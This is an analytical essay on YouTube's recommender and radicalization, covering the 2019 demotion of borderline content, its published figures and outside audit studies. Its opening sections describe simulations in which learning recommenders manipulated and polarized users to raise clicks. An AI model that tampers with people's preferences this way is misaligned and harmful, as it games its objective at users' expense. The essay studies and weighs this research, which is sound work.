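Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained programs to maximize only the current round's reward, and nearly all of them learned to defect, as intended. They then trained a population of these programs side by side, occasionally replacing the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same, but selection favored programs that gave up some reward in the current round to get more later.

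They found something similar in a simulated news site. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Adding the selection process made the recommenders more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site had usually lost all but one type of user. Someone who looked only at totals might have concluded that the site had changed everyone's interests, when many users had left.

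YouTube's live tests resembled that selection process, except that engineers compared the versions of the recommender and kept those that raised watch time. A version that gradually gave its viewers a taste for material that kept them watching would have won, if the test lasted long enough for their tastes to change. This is probably the best argument that the pre-2017 system could have changed its users, but it is an extrapolation from a simulation, and Krueger and colleagues did not study YouTube.

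Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined systems that do pursue later rewards. They imagined two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics, because responses depend on interests that the system can't observe. If recommendations can change those interests, the system can increase its later rewards by changing them, even without an explicit model of them.

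To see whether a program would learn to do this, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Showing users posts from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75 percent. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

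Suppose that ten right-wing posts raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40 percent to the limit of 75 percent. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Provoking the user first with the ten right-wing posts, each with a 10 percent chance of a click, would get 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16. Over only 18 recommendations, provoking the user would get 7 clicks, compared with 7.2 from showing left-wing posts throughout. Changing the user therefore increases total clicks only if enough recommendations remain afterward.

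The program learned, roughly, to spend the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, show posts from the other side for much of the second quarter, and then return to posts from the user's own side. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users but left the centrist alone, since it could not polarize that user. The same pattern appeared with users it had not been trained on.

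A much cruder program earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then recommended only the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their program kept learning to polarize people even though it could have earned nearly as much without doing so. One could also conclude that manipulation added little even in a simulation designed to permit it. In a real system, such a small advantage might disappear among the other things that affect whether people click.

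These simulations establish that a recommender can learn to change its users without being told to, but not that YouTube's did. In both, the researchers programmed in the effect of recommendations on users, so how strongly real videos change real people remains unknown. The polarizing program also worked by provoking users with content from the opposing side, whereas YouTube's critics describe people being led toward the extreme of their own side. The program had only three choices and a learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy given enough practice. YouTube's reinforcement learning system chose among millions of videos, and its window of a few hours gave no direct reward for a strategy that took weeks to work. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their experiment reveals little about how the problem would look on a real platform.

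Under one definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. Proving that YouTube's system does this would require comparing it with a version trained under that condition, which no outsider can produce. The definition also covers harmless influence, such as a recommender introducing people to jazz because they will later watch more of it.

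*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposed a way for companies to test a new recommender before releasing it. A company would train a model on past user behavior to predict how the recommender would shift people's preferences, then penalize shifts outside a range it considered safe. That range could be based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. However, it is hard to decide which changes are natural. Someone who becomes interested in politics independently should be able to get more political videos, and Kasirzadeh and Evans think there is not yet a solution for distinguishing such cases from tampering by the recommender.

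### Supply, demand and guest appearances

In *Right-Wing YouTube* (2022), the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips attributed much less influence to the recommender. They objected to treating extreme videos as an infection that people catch by exposure. They argued that YouTube made it cheap for individuals to produce political video and easy to find an audience, and that the new videos offered right-wing views that many people already wanted but established media did not provide. On this account, far-right viewing could have grown even if the recommender had no tendency to favor it.

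Roose's reporting supports part of this. In April 2012, a month after the change to watch time, YouTube let all uploaders earn money from ads, which previously only approved channels could do. Many right-wing hosts already made long video essays or filmed their podcasts, so they were well placed to benefit from both changes. But if watch time rewarded long political monologues, it gave people a reason to make them, so supply depended partly on the algorithm.

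Munger and Phillips also found that viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017, well before YouTube began demoting borderline content in 2019. This is evidence against the idea that the recommender kept drawing in more people until 2019, but the recommender may still have increased viewing before the peak. YouTube told Bergen that it had added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016, and in November 2017 it removed thousands of channels or stopped running ads on them. Either change could have contributed to the decline, as could a loss of interest after the election.

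Rebecca Lewis, a researcher who studied online extremism, gave more weight to the role of video creators. In *Alternative Influence*, a 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society, she mapped about 65 political commentators who appeared as guests on one another's shows across 81 channels. They ranged from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to white nationalists. A viewer who trusted a moderate host would hear that host treat a more radical guest as reasonable, and could then visit the guest's channel. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) emphasized that Lewis saw this as a deliberate effort to radicalize viewers. A later Medium essay, *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, objected to the media's constant focus on the algorithm.

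Cain's history fits her account at least as well as it fits the rabbit-hole explanation. Molyneux interviewed Jared Taylor, the editor of a white nationalist magazine, and after the 2016 election Cain was watching Taylor's channel. Roose doesn't establish whether the interview led Cain there. Molyneux's politics also seem to have moved to the right over those years, so a loyal viewer could have ended up watching more extreme videos without clicking on any new recommendations.

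Guest appearances and recommendations probably reinforced each other. When two hosts appear together, some of each host's viewers try the other's channel, and a system that learns from shared audiences will start recommending their videos together. The left-wing hosts whom Cain found in 2018 answered far-right videos on the same subjects so that YouTube would recommend their replies to the same viewers. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to know how people reached each video and what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else.

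## The 2019 demotion of borderline content

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content, its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. Zunger had proposed a similar change before he left Google. The 2019 change also covered videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, and YouTube's later figures combine the two groups. YouTube gave three examples: a phony miracle cure for a serious illness, the claim that the earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as the September 11 attacks.

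A day earlier, BuzzFeed had published an investigation of how recommendations steered viewers toward controversial and even prohibited videos, as Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next*. The investigation may have influenced the date, but YouTube could hardly have designed the system overnight. According to Hale, Chaslot predicted that the change would save thousands of people from rabbit holes. A critic in Scientific American welcomed the response but thought the problem was structural, because YouTube's business rewards whatever people watch most.

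The change affected only recommendations. Borderline videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results, and YouTube could still recommend them to the channel's subscribers. Someone who subscribed to a flat-earth channel could keep getting its videos on the homepage, while someone who had watched fifty of them without subscribing was supposed to stop getting more. The change protected newcomers better than it protected people who had subscribed because of earlier recommendations.

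YouTube began with a very small set of videos in the United States and expected the change to apply to less than 1 percent of the site's content. It extended the system to the United Kingdom in August 2019 (Tubefilter, *YouTube Expands New “Borderline Content”-Hunting Algorithm To The U.K*, 2019). By December it had added Ireland, South Africa and other English-language markets, and had begun introducing the system in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. By March 2021 the system covered every country where YouTube operates.

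### How YouTube identifies a borderline video

YouTube had overridden its recommender before 2019. In 2011 it built classifiers, programs that sort videos into categories, to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations. It demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015 and in 2016 stopped recommending videos likely to show minors in risky situations. So when YouTube began ranking by watch time in 2012, it already had a way to exclude videos regardless of how viewers responded. The 2019 system was harder to build because it had to judge whether claims were true, which can take more expertise than recognizing violence. For example, it may take a doctor to recognize a false medical claim.

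Outside evaluators first rate videos using public guidelines. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. Up to nine people rate each video, and YouTube brings in certified experts for some subjects, such as doctors for medical treatments (YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*). Engineers then train a model to predict the evaluators' consensus and use it to score videos that nobody has rated. By late 2019, YouTube was using these models to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

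As with YouTube's predicted survey ratings, the model is most reliable for cases like those in its training data. Mohan said in 2022 that YouTube had plenty of data on established conspiracy theories and was working to contain new ones before they spread (Tubefilter, 2022).

The resulting score estimates how likely a video is to be borderline. If YouTube classifies the video as borderline, that classification overrides the signals that would otherwise decide its ranking, including clicks, watch time and survey answers. In the earlier example, the conspiracy video gets 60 seconds of watch time per impression from the 50 people it fascinates, so for them it ranks above a cooking video that gets 10 seconds. If the system cut the conspiracy video's ranking score by 90 percent, the score would drop from 60 to 6 and the video would rank below the cooking video. If the system excluded the conspiracy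 video altogether, it would not be recommended, however high its predicted watch time.

YouTube hasn't published which method it uses. In 2021 it wrote that it demoted borderline videos. By January 2022 its website carried the stricter claim that YouTube did not proactively recommend them to anyone who hadn't subscribed to the channel.

Evaluators also help train a second model that estimates how authoritative a video is. They consider the speaker's expertise and reputation, whether the video delivers what it promises, and whether it is satire. For news and information, YouTube recommends videos with higher scores more often. If someone is watching a video that comes close to breaking the rules, YouTube may suggest videos from major news channels beside it.

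Because borderline videos are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag more harmless videos than borderline ones. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 videos are borderline, and the classifier flags 450 of them along with 1 percent of the rest, or 995 harmless videos. More than two-thirds of the flagged videos would then be errors. YouTube could reduce that share by flagging only videos with very high scores, but it would miss more borderline ones. It hasn't published its error rates, so outsiders can't tell what balance it chose.

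### What the 70 percent figure measures

YouTube has published several figures about borderline content, and they have different denominators.

| Published | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | less than 1% | share of the content on YouTube that the change would affect |
| June 2019 | fall of over 50% | borderline viewing that came from recommendations, US |
| December 2019 | fall of 70% | watch time on borderline videos from non-subscribed recommendations, US |
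| December 2019 | "a fraction of 1%" | borderline share of everything watched, US |
| 2021 | "significantly below 1%" | borderline viewing that comes from recommendations, probably as a share of all viewing |
| 2021 | target of under 0.5% | borderline views from recommendations as a share of all views |

The copy of YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) on Google's Indian blog gives the June figure as a fall in the number of views. The copy on YouTube's main blog gives the same figure as a fall in watch time, and researchers quoted it that way the following year. The two measures could differ if, for example, the videos YouTube stopped recommending were mainly the longest ones.

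YouTube calculated the 70 percent figure by comparing the average watch time of borderline videos from September 17 to October 14, 2019 with the level in January, when it began acting on them. It had made more than 30 changes in the meantime. The figure covers only recommended videos from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. It leaves out viewing that came through subscriptions, searches and links on other sites.

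Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline video in January, 50 of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. A 70 percent fall would cut those 50 hours to 15. If the other 50 hours didn't change, the total would fall to 65 hours, a drop of 35 percent. If only 20 of the 100 hours had come through such recommendations, the total would fall by 14 percent.

The other hours probably did change. Some people who no longer saw the videos on their homepage may have searched for them, which would offset part of the fall in the total. But fewer newcomers would also mean fewer future subscribers and fewer people sharing links, so the total would fall further.

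YouTube hasn't published what share of borderline viewing came from non-subscribed recommendations before 2019. In 2021 it wrote that borderline videos got most of their views from other sources, but by then it had been demoting them for two years. If 76 of every 100 hours had originally come from non-subscribed recommendations, a 70 percent cut would leave about 23, compared with 24 from everywhere else. The 2021 statement could therefore be true even if those recommendations had once supplied three-quarters of the viewing.

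The 70 percent figure also depends on which watch time YouTube counted. If it counted only videos that its classifier had flagged, the figure partly measures how well the recommender followed the classifier. Suppose the flagged videos accounted for 60 percent of borderline viewing from these recommendations, and viewing of the rest didn't change. A 70 percent fall in viewing of the flagged videos would then be a 42 percent fall overall. Some of the decline may also have come from deletions. In June 2019 YouTube banned videos that justify discrimination by claiming that one group is superior, as well as videos that deny well-documented violent events such as the Holocaust.

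YouTube didn't say what its figure of "significantly below 1%" was a percentage of. It was probably a share of all viewing on the site, since YouTube worded its 0.5 percent target that way. Tubefilter read it as a share of the views that borderline videos get, but if recommendations supplied less than 1 percent of those views, YouTube would probably have made a stronger claim than that "most" came from elsewhere.

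Even a small share of YouTube viewing can be a lot of video. If borderline recommendations made up 0.5 percent of the billion hours a day that YouTube reached in 2016, that would be 5 million hours a day, or an hour each for 5 million people. YouTube prefers to say that Americans spent more time on meditation videos than on all borderline content and harmful misinformation combined. Both can be true, but neither figure measures how concentrated the viewing was.

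### Fifteen months of recommendations

The best outside evidence on what happened comes from Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They collected recommendations from October 2018, more than three months before the announcement, to February 2020. Chaslot was by then affiliated with the Mozilla Foundation, which had accused YouTube, in *Congratulations, YouTube. Now Show Your Work*, of dismissing independent research. He was hardly neutral, but he and his colleagues published their list of channels and the videos they classified as conspiratorial.

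The researchers started with 250 of the most-subscribed English-language channels and followed recommendations until they had 12,000. They kept a cluster of about 1,100 that covered news and information. Each day their program took the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. It connected from the United States without cookies, so YouTube had no viewing history to use. The researchers analyzed the 1,000 most frequently recommended videos each day, which gave them more than 8 million recommendations.

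The researchers then trained a classifier on about 1,100 videos that they had labeled by hand. It used each video's title, description, tags, transcript and comments, and the wording of the comments accounted for about half of the result. One of the words in the comments that most strongly indicated a conspiracy video was "they". In a test on 340 other videos, 78 percent of those it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86 percent of the conspiratorial ones. To allow for false alarms, the researchers weighted each flagged video by its estimated probability of being conspiratorial, so a video with a score of 0.7 counted as 0.7 of a conspiracy video.

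Conspiracy videos made up almost 10 percent of the recommendations at their peak in late 2018. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3 percent around the beginning of June. The delay of more than two months fits YouTube's warning that the change would be gradual. But the peak came shortly before the announcement, so January was probably an unusually high starting point for YouTube's own comparison too, and some of the fall might have happened without the change.

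Faddoul and colleagues also weighted each recommendation by the number of views of the video it appeared beside. Suppose one video has 900,000 views and 2 conspiracy videos among its 20 suggestions, while another has 100,000 views and 10 among its 20. The unweighted share is 12 out of 40, or 30 percent. The weighted share is only 14 percent, because the first video has most of the views. The weighted share is closer to what viewers saw, and it fell less than the unweighted share. It peaked at almost 6 percent, fell until May 2019, then rose again. By early 2020 it was only 40 percent below its level at the time of the announcement.

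This doesn't contradict YouTube's 70 percent figure. YouTube measured watch time on everything it considered borderline, while the researchers counted conspiracy videos recommended alongside news and information videos, whether or not anyone watched them. YouTube's comparison also ended in October 2019, four months before theirs. But their results show that a single before-and-after figure can't reveal a later rebound.

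The researchers suggested that uploaders might have found ways around the system, or that YouTube might have been automating work it had previously done by hand or might have relaxed its criteria. Ten channels accounted for more than 20 percent of conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5 percent afterward. A change in public interest is unlikely to have made all ten nearly disappear from the recommendations together, so this is strong evidence that YouTube acted deliberately, and largely against whole channels.

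Meanwhile, the share of conspiracy recommendations going to five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that YouTube was exempting some large channels, but their classifier may partly explain the rise. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, found 28 videos from mainstream news organizations in the conspiracy data. Most were about UFOs, including one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens", and Buntain and colleagues thought some were misclassified. If news channels covered UFOs more often in late 2019, the classifier could have counted ordinary reporting as a revival of conspiracy theories.

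YouTube demoted some subjects much more thoroughly than others. The researchers found relatively few recommendations for videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or September 11, the three examples in the announcement, and none for conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. Most of the conspiracy videos they found concerned alternative science and history, religious prophecies, or political theories such as QAnon, which claims to reveal government secrets. They concluded that YouTube could detect conspiracy theories well enough and that the choice of which to demote was mainly a policy decision. That is plausible for well-known theories, though a classifier can also recognize a subject more easily if it has a distinctive vocabulary.

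They also found that YouTube was more likely to recommend a conspiracy video after another conspiracy video than after an ordinary one, though this tendency weakened during 2019. But on average, the recommended videos were no more conspiratorial than the one just watched. Because the program had no viewing history, the study can't show whether regular viewers of conspiracy videos saw the same improvement.

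### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

Even if YouTube stops recommending a video, people can find it through links elsewhere. Buntain and colleagues examined links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit from October 2018 through May 2019, using a 1 percent sample of tweets and about 79 million Reddit posts. They followed four groups of videos:

- the 6,752 videos that Faddoul and colleagues had classified as conspiratorial
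- about 86,000 videos of all kinds from 80 channels that often posted conspiracy videos
- about 41,000 videos from channels in the network of political commentators that Rebecca Lewis had mapped
- about 790,000 videos from mainstream news organizations, for comparison

They used an interrupted time series, a method that compares what happened after an event with what the earlier pattern would have predicted. Their model was

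ln(v_g,t + 1) = β₁ ln(v_t + 1) + β₂ ln(v_g,t−1 + 1) + β₃T(t) + β₄d(t)

Here v_g,t is the number of links to group g on day t, and v_t is the number of links to all YouTube videos that day. The second term accounts for the group's links on the previous day. T(t) changes from 0 to 1 on the day of the announcement, so β₃ measures a sudden change. d(t) is the number of days since then, so β₄ measures a gradual change. The researchers expected a gradual decline because YouTube was phasing in the demotion.

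| Videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as conspiratorial | −0.8% a day | −0.6% a day |
| From Lewis's network | −0.4% a day | −0.3% a day |
| From conspiracy channels | no significant change | sudden rise of about 16% |
| Mainstream news | +0.2% a day | +0.1% a day, after a sudden rise of about 10% |

Links to the conspiracy videos from outside YouTube declined after the demotion, but they would have declined even if people were sharing as many conspiracy videos as before. Faddoul and colleagues had found these videos among the most recommended of each day, so once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could enter the list, and people mostly share recent videos. The conspiracy channels' videos entered the data whether or not YouTube recommended them, and sharing of those videos showed no such decline.

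The results for Lewis's network avoid this problem, but the timing is odd. Buntain and colleagues cite a report by Nicolas Suzor of Queensland University of Technology, who found that the network's share of recommendations in a large sample fell from 7.8 percent in early February 2019 to 0.4 percent in the two weeks after February 15. Yet links to these videos did not clearly drop until mid-May. A slow decline in audiences could explain the three-month delay, but something else may have happened in May. Deletions don't seem to explain the drop, since about 92 percent of the videos were still on YouTube in July.

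Buntain and colleagues suggest two reasons why conspiracy channels as a whole didn't lose links. The channels may have switched to milder videos that YouTube would still recommend, or YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos with the nearest acceptable ones. In the second case, viewers would get less extreme videos, but often from the same channels. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and because it counts links rather than views, it can't show whether anyone watched more or less.

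By 2022 YouTube was considering whether to disable links to borderline videos or stop other websites from embedding them, though Mohan had reservations about both. It was also considering a warning screen for people who arrived through a link. An earlier measure suggests how much broader restrictions can reduce views. In 2017 YouTube limited recommendations of supremacist videos and restricted comments and sharing, and views of those videos fell by 80 percent on average. Unlike the 70 percent figure, this one covers views from every source, but it doesn't separate the effect of the recommender from that of the other restrictions.

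### Did borderline videos increase watch time?

YouTube maintains that borderline content was never good for watch time. Its most concrete evidence is its 2015 demotion of tabloid videos. Goodrow recounted that watch time fell at first and later recovered. In 2021 YouTube put the gain at 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with no limits on the videos.

The figure probably comes from a controlled experiment. YouTube's watch time grew about eightfold between late 2012 and late 2016, an average of roughly 11 percent every two and a half months. A before-and-after comparison would have included that growth, so a difference as small as 0.5 percent almost certainly means that YouTube compared viewers who got the new recommendations with others who got the old ones. The 0.5 percent gain was also sizable for a team that, by 2016, was pursuing improvements of 0.2 percent.

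Demoting conspiracy videos could affect YouTube differently from demoting tabloid videos. A picture of a baby in a pot may attract a click from almost anyone but disgust most people, so demoting tabloid videos could improve the site for nearly everyone. A flat-earth video bores most people but may hold a few for hours, so YouTube could lose some of its most devoted viewers by demoting conspiracy videos. YouTube hasn't published the effect of the 2019 demotion on total watch time, although its engineers routinely measure such effects.

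It also pointed out that people upload far more videos claiming the earth is flat than round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. By 2021, however, YouTube had spent two years keeping flat-earth videos out of recommendations, which would lower their views however engaging they were. Views per video also don't show how long people watch a flat-earth video when YouTube recommends it. YouTube's surveys found that borderline videos satisfied only a very small portion of viewers, but a personalized recommender is designed to find such small audiences.

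The watch time at stake was probably small. If borderline videos accounted for 0.5 percent of American viewing, and half of that came through non-subscribed recommendations, a 70 percent cut in that half would remove 0.175 percent of total watch time, even if nobody watched anything else instead. That is slightly less than the gain from one of the roughly 150 improvements that engineers found in 2016. This estimate supports Mohan's argument that YouTube had little financial reason to promote extreme videos. It also means that the company could have accepted Zunger's proposal years earlier without losing much watch time.

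Before 2019, the recommender was showing borderline videos to people who didn't subscribe to the channels, often enough that YouTube could later cut the resulting watch time by 70 percent. The original system ranked videos by predicted response, so it would have dropped these without a demotion if they hadn't held anyone's attention. Many of those viewers may already have been watching similar videos, so the watch time doesn't show that the recommender led people to extremes they hadn't sought.

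In the tabloid case, the recommender's objective seems to have favored immediate clicks and minutes over later watch time. A better measure of long-term watch time could have corrected that. But no better measure of time or satisfaction would fix the case of the flat-earth believer described earlier, who is satisfied but misinformed.

### Looser rules since 2023

YouTube has given no public sign of ending the demotion, but it has relaxed its rules on what it removes. By late 2023 it had dropped its ban on false claims about the 2020 US election. *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that changing the recommendations was never enough, because YouTube was still a major host of QAnon videos in 2020 and acted against many of the channels only under public pressure.

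In December 2024 YouTube went further and told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*. Previously, moderators removed videos if at least a quarter of the content broke the rules. TechSpot's *YouTube relaxes moderation rules to allow more controversial content* lists elections, race, gender, abortion and immigration among the subjects that qualify as in the public interest. YouTube also told moderators to ask their managers about doubtful cases instead of removing the videos outright. A YouTube spokesperson replied that such exceptions apply to only a small portion of videos, Mezha reported.

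YouTube added public-interest exceptions to its published rules in December 2025, including the rules on hate speech and misinformation (Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). It had already offered a chance to return to uploaders it had banned for repeatedly breaking its former rules on COVID-19 and elections. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced the offer in a September 2025 letter to a congressional committee (AP, *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation*). The banned uploaders included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the commentator Dan Bongino, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

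These changes concern removal, but they can also affect the demotion because YouTube defines borderline content by how close it comes to breaking the rules. Before December 2024, moderators would have removed an election video in which 40 percent of the content broke a rule. Now it may stay up. If the classifier flags it as borderline, people can still find it through search and subscriptions, so borderline viewing may grow even if the recommender works as well as before. If the classifier doesn't flag it, YouTube may recommend a video that it would previously have deleted.

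Where YouTube has dropped a rule altogether, it is unclear whether the classifier still counts violations of the old rule as borderline. YouTube could continue to demote false claims about the 2020 election as harmful misinformation, or it could tell its evaluators to ignore them. Uploaders would have trouble finding out. Buntain and colleagues complained in their study of the 2019 system that uploaders couldn't tell when YouTube had demoted their videos and therefore couldn't challenge the decision.

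YouTube still uses demotion for other purposes. In October 2026 it announced that it would recommend fewer Shorts that copy other people's videos, as Romero (2026) reported in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*. According to Rijo (2026) in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, YouTube set no start date for the change and no recovery period for affected channels, and it again gave them no screen for checking their status.

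## Audits that follow recommendations without a viewing history

Outsiders can't see YouTube's records of what it recommended to whom, but they can open a video and copy down the suggestions beside it. Audit studies do this many times to test the recommender. Many use a program with no viewing history, so YouTube can base its suggestions on little except the current video, the date and the program's location.

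### From a list of suggestions to a simulated viewer

Researchers choose seeds, which are the videos, channels or search terms where the program starts. The program opens each seed, records the recommendations, and then opens those. The records form a network with videos or channels as nodes and recommendations as links. Researchers can then simulate a viewer as a random walk, which picks one of the available links at each step.

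Pew Research Center (2018) ran 174,117 such walks over six weeks in the summer of 2018. Each started with a video from one of more than 14,000 English-language channels with at least 250,000 subscribers. The program then followed four recommendations in a row, picking each from five recommended videos. It came across 346,086 different videos, each only twice on average.

A link in the network shows that YouTube made a recommendation at least once, but not that many people followed it. Suppose there are four channels, and each of their videos comes with 20 suggestions:

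| Channel | Where its 20 suggestions lead |
|---|---|
| A, a news network | 19 to A, 1 to B |
| B, a podcast | 18 to A, 2 to C |
| C, a provocateur | 19 to A, 1 to D |
| D, a white nationalist | 20 to A |

Someone who always clicked on the most extreme suggestion would get from the news network to the white nationalist in three clicks. But the chance that a random walk follows this path is 1/20 × 2/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 4,000. If a million people start at the news network and each makes three random clicks, about 250 reach the white nationalist. If only half of the remaining viewers click at each step, about 31 do.

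Real people don't click at random, so the number who reach D can vary even when the network stays the same. If 1,000 of the million always choose the most extreme suggestion, all 1,000 reach D, four times as many as the random walk predicts. If everyone avoids C, nobody reaches D.

Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated viewers who preferred some videos to others. Blindly following recommendations led to niche content, but viewers who chose by preference rarely picked it, which could cause the recommender to show it less. This may explain why audits find paths that few people take, though the simulation doesn't show how many people took them on YouTube.

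### Chaslot's crawl of the 2016 election

Chaslot's program searched for a candidate's name and then clicked on the first recommended video six times in a row. It repeated this many times from an account with no viewing history and averaged the results, according to AlgoTransparency, the website where he and his colleagues publish their findings. On the eve of the 2016 US election, more than 80 percent of the recommended videos were favorable to Trump, whether the program had searched for "Trump" or "Clinton". Chaslot published this result a few weeks later, in a post quoted in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022).

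In 2018 the Guardian reviewed 1,000 of the most-recommended videos in his database and judged which candidate each was likely to have helped. Just over a third were neutral or unrelated to the election. Of the other 643, 551 favored Trump and 92 favored Clinton, as Katzowitz reports in *Did YouTube's recommended videos swing the election for Trump?* Pro-Trump videos therefore made up 86 percent of the partisan videos and 55 percent of all 1,000.

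YouTube said it strongly disagreed with the Guardian's methodology, data and conclusions, arguing that its recommendations reflect what people search for, how many videos are available, and what people choose to watch. The number of available videos matters because if 86 percent of all partisan election videos on YouTube favored Trump, a program choosing among them at random would have produced the same split. To show that the recommender added to the imbalance, Chaslot or the Guardian would have needed to compare the videos it recommended with those it could have recommended.

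Pointing to viewers' choices is a less effective defense for YouTube, because a recommender trained on what people watch will favor the campaign whose videos hold their attention better. This is close to what Chaslot alleged.

The 86 percent figure also measures support for a candidate, not extremism. Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* makes this point, although it wrongly describes the recommendations as favoring whichever candidate Chaslot had searched for. A mainstream interview that made Trump look good would count toward Trump's total. Chaslot found dozens of videos promoting conspiracy theories about Clinton, including claims that she had Parkinson's disease, but the Guardian's count doesn't separate these from ordinary campaign material.

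Chaslot later tracked other subjects. He told MIT Technology Review that recommendations for searches such as "vaccines facts" and "global warming" pushed viewers toward conspiracy theories and videos hostile to science. He had picked the search terms himself, so his results don't show how often this happened across the site. His 2016 crawl is still valuable because nobody can collect that year's recommendations now.

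### Commenters who moved toward the alt-right

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, tried to measure whether people moved toward extreme channels over several years. They presented the study at a conference in January 2020. It covered 349 channels, including 68 belonging to media organizations such as Vox and Vice News. The researchers sorted the other 281 into three communities:

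- The Intellectual Dark Web (85 channels) is a loose group of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects like race and IQ.
- The alt-lite (112 channels) denies being white supremacist but often flirts with white supremacist ideas.
- The alt-right (84 channels) includes open advocates of white nationalism, and the researchers used this label only for the most extreme channels.

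For most channels, two of the researchers each watched at least five minutes of video and chose a label. They agreed about 76 percent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Viewing histories are private, so the team collected 72 million public comments by nearly 6 million people. They identified people who had commented only on videos from the milder communities during a given period, then looked for their comments on alt-right videos in later years.

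About 1.25 million people commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos in 2017. In 2018, more than 60,000 of them commented on at least one alt-right video. Ribeiro and colleagues report this as roughly 12 percent because they counted only people they could still track in 2018. It is about 5 percent of the original 1.25 million.

People who had commented only on media channels were less likely to go on to comment on alt-right videos. In the more recent groups, about 4 percent of them commented on one or two, compared with about 8 percent of people from the milder communities. Less than 1 percent commented on three or more, compared with 3 to 4 percent.

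The researchers also traced the earlier comments of people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018. About 40 percent had previously commented only on videos from the two milder communities, and far more of these came from the alt-lite than from the Intellectual Dark Web. Among people who commented on one or two alt-right videos, 23.3 percent had started with the alt-lite alone and 7.6 percent with the Intellectual Dark Web alone.

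These figures are good evidence that many people who commented on milder channels later commented on alt-right ones, but it is less certain that this amounts to radicalization. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) objected that few viewers comment and that some comment to provoke. One of Peterson's most popular videos had 4.7 million views but only about 10,000 comments. Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 random comments and found only 5 that criticized the video, so hostile visitors probably don't explain the result. But commenters may differ from people who only watch.

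The study also didn't track movement away from the alt-right. If 60,000 people moved toward it while 60,000 moved away, there would be no overall drift. Alt-right channels had also published only a little over a fifth of their videos before 2016, so someone who already held white nationalist views in 2012 might have had few such videos to comment on until years later, and would then look like a convert.

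Comments don't record how people found a video. The commenters could have followed recommendations, searched, clicked a link on another site, or discovered the channel through a guest appearance. Ribeiro and colleagues write that their work provides little insight into why people moved.

### Simulated walks between the communities

To study the recommender itself, Ribeiro and colleagues separately collected recommendations between May and July 2019. They connected through seven locations in four countries without logging in, and gathered about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations. The channel recommendations came from a list on each channel's page, which is a different feature from the Up Next panel and autoplay.

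The researchers combined the recommendations into two networks with channels as nodes, and weighted each link according to how often it appeared. Each simulated walk began at a channel chosen with probability proportional to its subscriber count and lasted up to five steps. They ran 10,000 walks from each community and counted how many reached each of the other communities.

| Start and destination | Channel recommendations | Video recommendations |
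|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Dark Web to alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Intellectual Dark Web to alt-right | 1.5% | no figure given |
| Alt-lite to alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |
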